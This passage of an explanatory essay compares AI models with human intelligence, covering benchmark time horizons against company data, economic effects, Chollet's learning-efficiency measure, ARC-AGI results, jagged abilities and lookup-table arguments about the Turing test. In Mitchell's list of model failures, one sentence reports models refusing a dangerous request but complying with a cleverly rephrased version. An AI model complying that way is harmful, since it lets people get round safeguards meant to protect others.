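The pilot had no group working without AI, so it compares two models but can't show how much either one helps. It does suggest that newer models produce real gains for people as well as better scores, at least on this task. But a script's running time is very easy to measure, so the gain may not extend to work that is harder to measure, such as choosing what to research.

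### Benchmark horizons against company data

METR recently estimated that leading models have a 50% time horizon of about a working week, meaning they succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. OpenAI's agents, however, finish less than half of tasks that take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that gaps like this make benchmark-based forecasts badly misleading.

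Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons and compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For matching models, the benchmark-based horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. When Naam instead used an estimate of the best horizon available on September 1 (26.7 hours), the ratios rose to 133 and 177. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

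OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Suppose the success rate is 46% for tasks of about 2.8 hours and 35% for tasks of about 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale. METR's usual curve through those two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is close to Naam's, though it depends on extending the curve to much shorter tasks.

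Critics replied that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't there, or to use a file that no longer exists. Ordinary work includes such tasks, but benchmark designers try to remove them.

Impossible tasks would shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. METR reported horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 of 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, a model with those horizons on the remaining tasks would have to succeed on 94% of them to reach 80% overall. On the same curve of success rate against task length, it would do that only for tasks of about 7 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be a tenth as long. Its 50% horizon would fall only to about 6.6 hours. If 20% of tasks were impossible, a model could reach 80% only by succeeding on all the others.

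So impossible tasks could explain much of a 33-fold gap at 80% success. They explain much less of the gap at 50%, where the horizon is 40 hours on METR's tasks and an estimated 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data, a ratio of about 18. METR's figure is uncertain, but even 17 hours, the lower end of the range calculated earlier, is nearly eight times the OpenAI estimate.

Another objection is that the index may not be a good guide to time horizons, particularly for tasks longer than most of those METR has used. Under Epoch AI's rule that about five points correspond to a doubling, a ten-point error would change the horizon by a factor of four. Anthropic's models may also be far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. That could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which use the best model available, but not the gaps between matching models. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable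 data.

The two kinds of data also count success differently. OpenAI's figures do not count an agent as finishing without help if it needs one short hint, even if the hint took a researcher a minute and the agent saved three hours. Task times may differ too, because a researcher who has worked with a program for years may need two hours to fix a fault that would take an equally skilled newcomer two days. If company estimates assume an insider and benchmark times come from newcomers, the same task will look much shorter in the company's data.

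These objections make the exact ratio unreliable, but Naam is probably right that METR's horizons greatly overstate how long agents can work unaided on ordinary assignments. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did. This claim is harder to judge, because impossible tasks would hold down the 80% horizon more and more as models approached the highest success rate they could achieve, and because researchers were changing what they delegated over the same months.

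### Capable models, quiet statistics

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another AI company, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models looked more capable than their economic impact implied. OpenAI had made a similar point that month in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), writing that "not much about the world changed" when computers became able to converse like people.

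A year later, AI revenue no longer fits that description. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 that the article covers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

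Revenue measures what customers pay, which can differ from what they gain. Todd thinks revenue is more likely to understate the gain, because competition from free models keeps prices low. But some customers may be paying for trials that will bring no benefit, and much of the spending comes from technology companies that use AI to build more AI.

Use of AI agents is spreading too. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed data from Codex, OpenAI's agent. They found that the number of active users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside the original audience of software developers. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

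Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, but adoption was much lower and more uneven outside the company. The study comes from OpenAI and its contractors, and it counts requests and text, not finished work. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025, but the company didn't necessarily get 13 times as much legal work done.

US jobs data show very little effect from AI so far. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million jobs. The bank also estimated that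 construction jobs linked to data centres were 319,000 above their earlier trend.

Those layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while another may stop hiring because of AI and never appear in the count. AI could also have a large economic effect while unemployment stays low. If AI made every accountant twice as productive and customers wanted twice as much accounting, output would double without anyone losing a job.

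Sutskever's remark therefore still describes the labour market fairly well, but not spending on AI. The difference could exist because companies need time to reorganise, heavy use is expensive, and as recently as March the agents' unaided success rates on multi-hour tasks were half what they are now. If these are the main reasons, the economic effects should grow even if models stop improving, but if the main reason is that most jobs depend on skills that benchmarks don't measure, better scores will have less effect.

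### How much saturation could deliver

Suppose models got full marks on every question a benchmark can pose, and this ability carried over to every work task that someone can check. Amdahl's law then gives an upper limit on how much more people could produce in the same working time. The table compares the gain if these tasks need no human time with the gain if they still need a tenth of the original time for instructions and checking. The annual figure spreads the second gain over ten years.

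| Share of work that is checkable | Output if it needs no human time | Output if it needs a tenth of the time | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.22 times | 2.0% |
| 40% | 1.67 times | 1.56 times | 4.6% |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times | 13.6% |

Output per hour in the United States has grown by about 2% a year over the long run. Even if only a fifth of all work were checkable, saturation could therefore roughly double that rate for a decade. This would be a large economic effect, and it wouldn't require models to have good judgement or to think as people do.

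The table assumes that people who save time find equally valuable work to do and that every employer adopts the technology within ten years. It also leaves out the cost of running the models. The experience of AI companies, which have the best access and the most enthusiastic staff, suggests that skill on benchmarks carries over only partly to real work. Actual gains would be smaller than the table shows until agents could handle unclear instructions and unfamiliar software as well as they handle tests.

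Benchmark saturation alone doesn't support forecasts of explosive growth. Such growth would require AI to do nearly all work, including work that is hard to score, because a remaining 20% of human work limits the total gain to a factor of five. AI research may offer a way around that limit if models that excel at checkable tasks help researchers build models with better judgement, which would raise the share of work that AI can do. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year, but its evidence came mostly from well-defined tasks.

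## How models differ from people in learning and in their mistakes

A benchmark score measures how well a model does after training, regardless of how much training it needed. François Chollet objected to this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that developers can give a system skill at almost any single task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. The $30 chess gadget plays well because its programmers understood chess, so its skill is evidence of their intelligence rather than its own.

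### Dividing skill by what it took

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Without its weights for different tasks, his formula is roughly:

intelligence = average over many tasks of [skill × difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the test differs from what the system has practised. If the system can pass with answers it memorised in practice, difficulty is 0 and it gets no credit. Prior knowledge is the useful information a system starts with, and experience is the useful information it gains from practice.

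Suppose three systems each win 80% of their games at a new card game, which has a difficulty of 0.5 for all of them. The table gives knowledge in units of what one practice game teaches.

| System | Skill | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 0.002 |
| Heavy practiser | 0.8 | 100 | 1,999,900 | 0.0000002 |
| Hand-written program | 0.8 | 2,000,000 | 0 | 0.0000002 |

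All three would score the same on a benchmark, but on Chollet's measure the quick learner is 10,000 times as intelligent as the other two. The hand-written program never practised, but it scores low because its programmers supplied everything it needed. Someone who only wants a strong opponent at cards has no reason to prefer the quick learner, but the difference matters when the rules change and each system has to learn again.

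Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because he defines difficulty, prior knowledge and experience by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain tasks. No general method can find the shortest program, for reasons closely related to the halting problem, so comparisons of people with models rely on rough counts.

### Millions of words against trillions

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares how much language people and models learn from. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had 50,000 times as much language as the person, and one trained on 100 trillion has had 500,000 times as much.

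Part of that gap is due to breadth, since no adult knows as much law, chemistry and Portuguese as a leading model does. If 10 trillion tokens gave a model the equivalent of 1,000 separate educations, each would have taken 10 billion tokens, still 50 times what a person gets.

Another reply is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution did their early training. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the parameters of a trained model, which take up terabytes. (The genome's three billion letters, at two bits each, come to less than one gigabyte.) He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings for learning and goals to direct it, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

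Chollet's formula counts the information a system starts with and ignores how long evolution took to find it. A lifetime of words comes to about 1 gigabyte. Adding the whole genome, which Patel puts at 3 gigabytes, brings the total to 4 gigabytes. Ten trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes, 10,000 times as much.

Even so, prior knowledge can greatly speed up people's learning. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and keys no longer looked like what they were. Players finished the original in under two minutes but took more than 20 to finish the redrawn version. A program that starts without knowledge of what ladders are for is like a person playing the redrawn version, so comparing its practice time with that of a person playing the original is unfair. This objection is weaker for language models, which have read a great deal about ladders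 before they play the game.

Counts of text leave out what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including this brings a childhood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, narrowing the gap to roughly a thousandfold. He doubts that the extra data explains human intelligence, since people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else.

A more technical reply is that brains are simply bigger. They have around 100 trillion connections, against perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, and larger models need less data. Patel tests this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error (its loss) falls as it grows and reads more:

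loss = constant + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. When developers split their computing budget optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would eliminate the parameter term. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the loss, which would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten. Larger models alone therefore can't close a gap of thousands, at least with the usual training methods.

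Small neural networks can learn from little data if the task is narrow. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training one from scratch for an hour and a half on a gaming graphics card, using only about 1,000 of Chollet's puzzles. The network solved 44% of a public test set but only 7% of the harder second version. It can only do puzzles of this type.

Patel's strongest evidence is that, after pretraining, AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single office skill, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without 100 professors. The companies' spending on such material, which Patel puts at billions of dollars a year, is hard to explain if a handful of examples would work nearly as well. However, they might buy more examples than their models need, because more examples still make a better product.

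Models can still have a large economic effect despite these differences. A person who had to read every public program before writing one would never start work, but a company can train a model that inefficiently once and spread the cost over billions of conversations.

### Learning that lasts

A model's parameters normally stop changing once its developers release it, so a user's correction carries over to a later conversation only if it is in the text the model receives.

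In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that large companies weren't getting humanlike work out of language models mainly because the models don't retain what they learn between sessions. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to make them tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. After he had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, a model would start making good suggestions for the next one, but it lost that understanding of his taste when the session ended.

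Patel's analogy is a saxophone class in which the teacher sends each pupil away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. No pupil learns the saxophone, however good the instructions become. Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped there, automation would eliminate less than 25% of white-collar employment. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

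Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that people probably learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. On this view, models lack nothing essential, though they are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. They are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that other weaknesses held models back more on most tasks, and that a little extra training would probably have solved Patel's transcript problem.

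Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that AI companies were building skills into models one at a time, which would be pointless if a system that learned like a person were close.

Continually updating a model can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older skills. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has unusual expertise, but also a reason to be optimistic, because he co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning.

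The most practical reply to Patel is that models already learn within a long prompt and can write down what they learn. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play unfamiliar games with no training on those games. Each agent tries a few moves and records in files the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. It can consult those files after its earlier text has dropped out of the prompt. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's puzzle benchmarks.

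Patel had anticipated this reply. He found that a coding agent often undid improvements it had made with him, because the summary of their session left out the reasons for them. Written notes should work best for rules that are easy to put into words, such as those of a puzzle game, and worst for something like an editor's sense of timing. Frieder's agents also worked under a nine-hour limit, while the job Patel had in mind takes six months to learn, so success within that limit is weak evidence that an agent could learn the job.

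Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The speed of progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing that it could ask deep questions or start new fields. Patel thinks the same persistence at well-defined problems is even more useful in AI research than in mathematics, because companies want methods that work and don't need new theory for its own sake.

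This is a concession that AI may not need to learn as people do before it can speed up the research that would give it that ability. It also implies an earlier date for learning on the job. A system as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 would presumably need to learn that way, and Patel had given only even odds of that by 2032.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion published eleven days later, Patel (2026) still holds that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities, and that they are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

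In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts that models will become superhuman at the engineering behind AI research, but expects this to make experiments easier without changing the nature of the models much. The disagreement is partly about whether a benchmark can measure lasting learning. Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, which researchers could test thousands of times a day. If that skill carries over to learning a job, automated research could improve it quickly; otherwise, each real test of job learning takes months.

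### Unfamiliar tasks and the ARC-AGI series

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to make it hard to score well through extensive training alone. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each one uses a rule the solver should not have seen before.

| Version | What the solver does | Human results | Best results reported in late 2026 | Examples of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
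| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid | 97% and 98% for two testers; 64% average for online workers | 97.5–98.5% | 67 cents for Vakde's whole run (44%) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with harder rules | At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts | 91.25% (contest entry) | $0.20 per puzzle for the 2025 winner (24%) |
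| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Works out the rules and goal of a game by playing it | People can solve every game | 81.2% on the standard setup; 100% with more memory | $26,000 and $19,000 per run for GPT-6 Astra on the two setups |

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that online workers averaged 64% on the first version's public evaluation puzzles, but that 99% of those puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them. The claim that people can solve every puzzle therefore describes a group, and an ordinary person working alone would miss quite a few.

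Models made little progress on the first version until reasoning systems arrived in 2024. No system scored above 5% on the second version in early 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, but by that December GPT-5.1 had reached 17.6% and GPT-5.2 Pro 54.2%. A year later, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's contest entry scored 91.25% on private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous winner. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, so Chen could not use the largest commercial models.

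Many successful systems use what ARC Prize calls refinement loops. An agent writes a program that might express the puzzle's rule, runs it on the example grids, compares the output with the correct answers and revises the program. Every puzzle comes with examples that can be used to grade these attempts. Training works well on tasks that can be checked this way, so it suits these puzzles even though they were meant to resist it.

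Knowledge that programmers build into a system can also account for part of its score. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, combined hand-written pattern detectors with a search for short programs and used no neural network. Their system solved 13.33% of the second version's public evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. They see this as a modest form of fluid intelligence, but Chollet's formula would count every detector they wrote against the system.

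ARC-AGI-3 removes the worked examples. An agent enters a simple turn-based game without instructions and has to explore, work out what its moves do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so nobody can memorise them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% soon after the launch. GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect score, mentioned earlier, came in early September.

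Much of that rise came from giving models a memory of what they had done. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. A second setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the provider adapter. NVIDIA (2026) had already raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building a more elaborate agent system around it.

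The newest models show the same gap. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. Using one setup for every company makes comparisons between models fairer, but the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because people don't forget their reasoning between moves.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently. On almost every level, it took fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize tested. More thinking lowered the cost of a run on the standard setup from $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at maximum effort, where the model wasted fewer moves. This is strong evidence against the claim that models can't handle unfamiliar tasks. At least for small games that wait for the player to move, it also conflicts with Patel's remark in November that people master new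 video games much faster than AI does.

But counting actions measures only the experience a player gains inside the game, while Chollet's formula also includes everything the player learned beforehand. Developers can generate thousands of puzzle games and train on them without seeing the hidden test games, and outsiders can't tell how much of this a company has done. Even if a model needed a million practice games before it could learn new ones quickly, it can now do so, though perhaps only with games of that kind.

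ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in early 2027, will test whether the ability extends to tasks that require new ideas and not just new combinations of known ones. If models again go from almost nothing to nearly full marks within months, it will be harder to argue that unfamiliar tasks mark a lasting difference between models and people. Such a test may be difficult to build because its grader must be able to recognise an idea nobody has had.

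### Jagged abilities and odd mistakes

Melanie Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review is about jaggedness, which means doing very well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find no harder. Her main example is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because their size doesn't affect the count. A solver that subtracts the five smaller kiwis gets 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems included such irrelevant remarks.

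Mitchell gives other examples. Models answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. They write confident summaries of books that don't exist. They refuse a dangerous request but comply with a cleverly phrased version of it. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, who said in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Failures like these go out of date quickly. Strange Loop Canon's *LLMs have special intelligence, not general, and that's plenty*, written just after Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, lists crosswords, sudoku, Wordle and mazes as things Claude 3 could not do. Models that can work out unseen games should solve most mazes easily. The kiwi result is from 2025 or earlier, before any of the models that solved open problems in mathematics, so it is poor evidence of how those models handle an irrelevant remark. Their success on hard problems doesn't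 show that they handle one well either, because jaggedness means that one skill doesn't guarantee another.

More recent cases show the same general pattern, though some of the earlier examples no longer hold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, yet did badly at two-dimensional puzzle games. In one game, no leading model got past the first level on the official setup. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and condense its history, the model solved all six levels. The failure was largely a memory problem that those two settings could fix, though it had looked like a strange gap in the model's intelligence.

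Other failures may have deeper causes. The lower limit on factual errors, described earlier, is one reason a model invents a book when it has no information and its training rewards guessing. Weak judgement on open-ended work has lasted through several generations of models. Mitchell blames the way models learn. In her account, people seek out information and act on the world, whereas a language model passively predicts text and has no body. Passive prediction describes pretraining better than it describes agents, which now explore games and test their own guesses, but most agents still have no body.

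People's abilities are uneven too. Most adults can follow a complicated family quarrel but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. Their performance also depends on how a problem is worded. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, and far more of them succeed when the rule is about under-age drinking than when it is about letters and numbers, though the logic is identical. People might seem to have no general reasoning ability if they were judged only by their failures on tasks like these.

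People and models are both uneven in ability, but they differ in which failures go together. A person who solves hard problems can usually solve easy ones, but users can't assume this of a model. Developers can fix each failure once someone has found it and written a test for it, but users can still run into failures that nobody has tested for.

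## Whether a difference that no test reveals would matter

Once someone has written a test for a failure, developers can train models to pass it. This creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks a difference from human intelligence would remain:

1. Any difference either shows up in some repeatable test or shows up in none.
2. If it shows up in a repeatable test, developers can train a model on that test until the difference disappears.
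3. If it shows up in no repeatable test, nobody can say what the difference is or why anyone should care about it.

The three premises would imply that no difference can both last and matter. The first is true by logic alone, so the argument depends on the other two, and both have exceptions.

### Closing one gap at a time

Training can remove a difference in scores without removing the difference the test was meant to measure. Suppose people and models have ten hours to learn an invented language from a textbook, and then must translate 50 sentences. People average 40 correct answers and the best model gets 15. Its developers then generate 100,000 other invented languages and train the model on them, and its score rises to 45.

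The model now learns invented languages quickly, which is a real skill. But if the next test is about repairing an unfamiliar machine, the model may learn as slowly as before. All 100,000 practice languages would lower its score on Chollet's measure, skill-acquisition efficiency.

A defender of the dilemma could reply that developers can train the model on machine repair too. They probably can, but the dilemma requires a single model that passes every test, which is the strong reading of the trainability claim. Even if models eventually caught up on every test, people could stay ahead on each new one for its first few months. The record of many tests would show that difference, though no single test would show it for long.

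Testers could look for this difference by freezing a model and writing tests of kinds its developers had not prepared for. If frozen models kept matching people on such tests, there would be little reason to think that people learn in a way models can't. But outsiders rarely know what the developers prepared for.

### Trials that nobody can repeat

Some differences show up only in events that are too long, expensive or unusual to repeat. Suppose 30% of research programmes led by people succeed within ten years, compared with 10% of those led by a model. Researchers would need about 60 programmes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, and they would need far more to train a model on the outcomes.

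Yet this difference is easy to state, and a funder who ignored it and chose the model would lose two-thirds of the successes. A difference can therefore matter greatly without showing up in any test that developers could train on.

The example doesn't show that such a difference exists. Developers can train models on shorter parts of the work, such as choosing the next experiment. The improvement might carry over to whole programmes, but nobody would know for years whether it had.

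### Same answers, different workings

Other differences concern how a system produces its answers. Suppose two calculators add numbers below 1,000. One stores all million sums in a table, and the other adds digit by digit and carries. They get the same score on every test in that range, but anyone who opened them could describe the difference. The difference also matters when someone needs to add larger numbers.

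A harder case is a machine that answers any question well. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed judging machines by their answers alone. In its imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

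Turing accepted that a machine might fail the imitation game because it thinks very differently from a person. But he saw no need to worry about this if a machine could play the game well. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could give any number of good answers without being intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further reply from the interrogator, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and again types the next line.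 The machine would pass any hour-long test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Jones seems brilliant until we find out how he does it. Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies, looking them all up, involves no intelligence. He doesn't require a machine to work as a person does, and would call Martians with a very different psychology intelligent.

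### The reply from size

No one could build Block's machine for an hour of ordinary conversation. If a model uses 50,000 different tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens, but only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Most of those prompts are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too numerous for a model to store an answer to each. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) uses an estimate that English carries about five bits of information per word. At that rate, a hundred tokens, or about 75 words, carry 375 bits, which gives roughly 2³⁷⁵, or 10¹¹³, sensible prompts. A model with 5 trillion parameters can store only about 10¹⁴ bits. To answer a large share of those prompts well, it must compress, working out a huge number of answers from much less stored information.

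Shieber uses the same kind of calculation to defend Turing's test. He estimates that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits and generously rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. Even then, a table of replies would run out of space after about 140 words, less than a minute of speech. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowers the limit to about 27 seconds by also accounting for the speed of light, since a machine can't use stored replies that are too far away to reach in time.

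A machine might also pass by luck, so Shieber proposes testing it on many randomly chosen conversations. If it could reply sensibly in only half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing so in at least three-quarters of a sample of 1,000 would be about 1 in 10²⁷. This calculation requires a random sample, so it doesn't apply to a benchmark of published questions.

Block had anticipated the objection about size, and estimated that an hour's test would need a table of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Anyone who changes the definition to exclude enormous tables has accepted that a machine's inner workings matter. Block seems to be right about the definition, but Shieber's argument is enough for judging real machines, since none of them can be the one Block describes.

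In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the lookup table to argue that a computer could in principle pass any conversational test. A finite table could hold replies for every conversation short enough for a person to have. People who think computers can never pass must therefore argue that the program would need impossible resources to run or to write. Aaronson sees little hope of anyone proving that soon.

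Aaronson also discusses a reply based on program size, which he credits to earlier writers. According to this reply, a lookup table would understand nothing, but a compact program that passed the test would need "representations of abstract concepts, capacities for learning and reasoning" and much else that we expect to find in a mind. He finds the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, because it would make a program's sentience depend on its efficiency.

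### What compression shows about understanding

Compression shows that a system uses patterns instead of storing every answer. A table of sums for every pair of 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, while a few lines of code can calculate them all. But few people would say that a calculator understands numbers, so compression alone doesn't establish understanding.

The patterns may also be superficial. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It searched for key words, so a sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It was remarkably good at fooling people in short conversations. Block suggests that a machine with some stored conversations and a set of such tricks might do as well as most people in Turing's test.

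A large language model has room for a very big bag of tricks. Five trillion parameters take up about 10 trillion bytes, enough for 10 billion rules of 1,000 characters each. The reply from size rules out a complete table, but not a bag of tricks this big.

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that a machine made of millions of specialised modules could be generally intelligent, because human expertise is also mostly brittle and confined to particular subjects. If that is right, finding a collection of narrow tricks inside a model would not by itself show that it differs in kind from people.

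Success on new questions is better evidence of understanding than compression alone, especially when the questions cover many subjects. A trick based on the word "father" won't help solve a chess problem or an unpublished physics calculation. Aaronson suggests that when we ask whether someone knows Spanish, we may be asking whether they have a method for answering a large, perhaps unlimited, set of questions in a reasonable time. By that standard, a model that can reliably answer new questions in Spanish knows Spanish. Whether it also has experiences is a separate question, and we can't answer it from the model's size.

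### The 2026 dispute over human-level intelligence

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that language models already have human-level general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main arguments. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They point out that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and argue that we should judge machines the same way.

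Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, describes how researchers divide the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They concluded that leading models had reached the first two, and noted that few people reach the third. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more than the 30% needed to meet Turing's forecast.

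Chen and his co-authors think a machine can be intelligent without a body, goals of its own or an efficient way of learning. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who reached it in a year. The two are equally good at chess, but most people would expect the faster learner to do better if both took up an unfamiliar game.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous with the example of a lookup table, which shows that a system with no intelligence can give good answers. He considers the table's size irrelevant, and adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the universe. His point about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which Chen and his co-authors deny.

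Maudlin also argues, more convincingly, that humanlike answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when engineers have built a system to produce them. A quick look is normally enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. This is a good reason to distrust fluent conversation, but a weaker reason to discount a proof of an open problem, because nobody had an answer for the machine to imitate.

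Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that the comparison with people is unfair. We don't fully understand how human minds work, but we know that language models predict tokens, and Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. On this view, we could show that a model has general intelligence only if token prediction couldn't fully explain its behaviour. But knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain how it found a particular proof. The standard would also be odd if applied to people, who would stop meeting it once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

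Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that models and people can reach similar answers in different ways. They cite an experiment in which both rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident ratings. A test can reveal this difference by scoring confidence as well as ratings, so developers can train models to reduce it.

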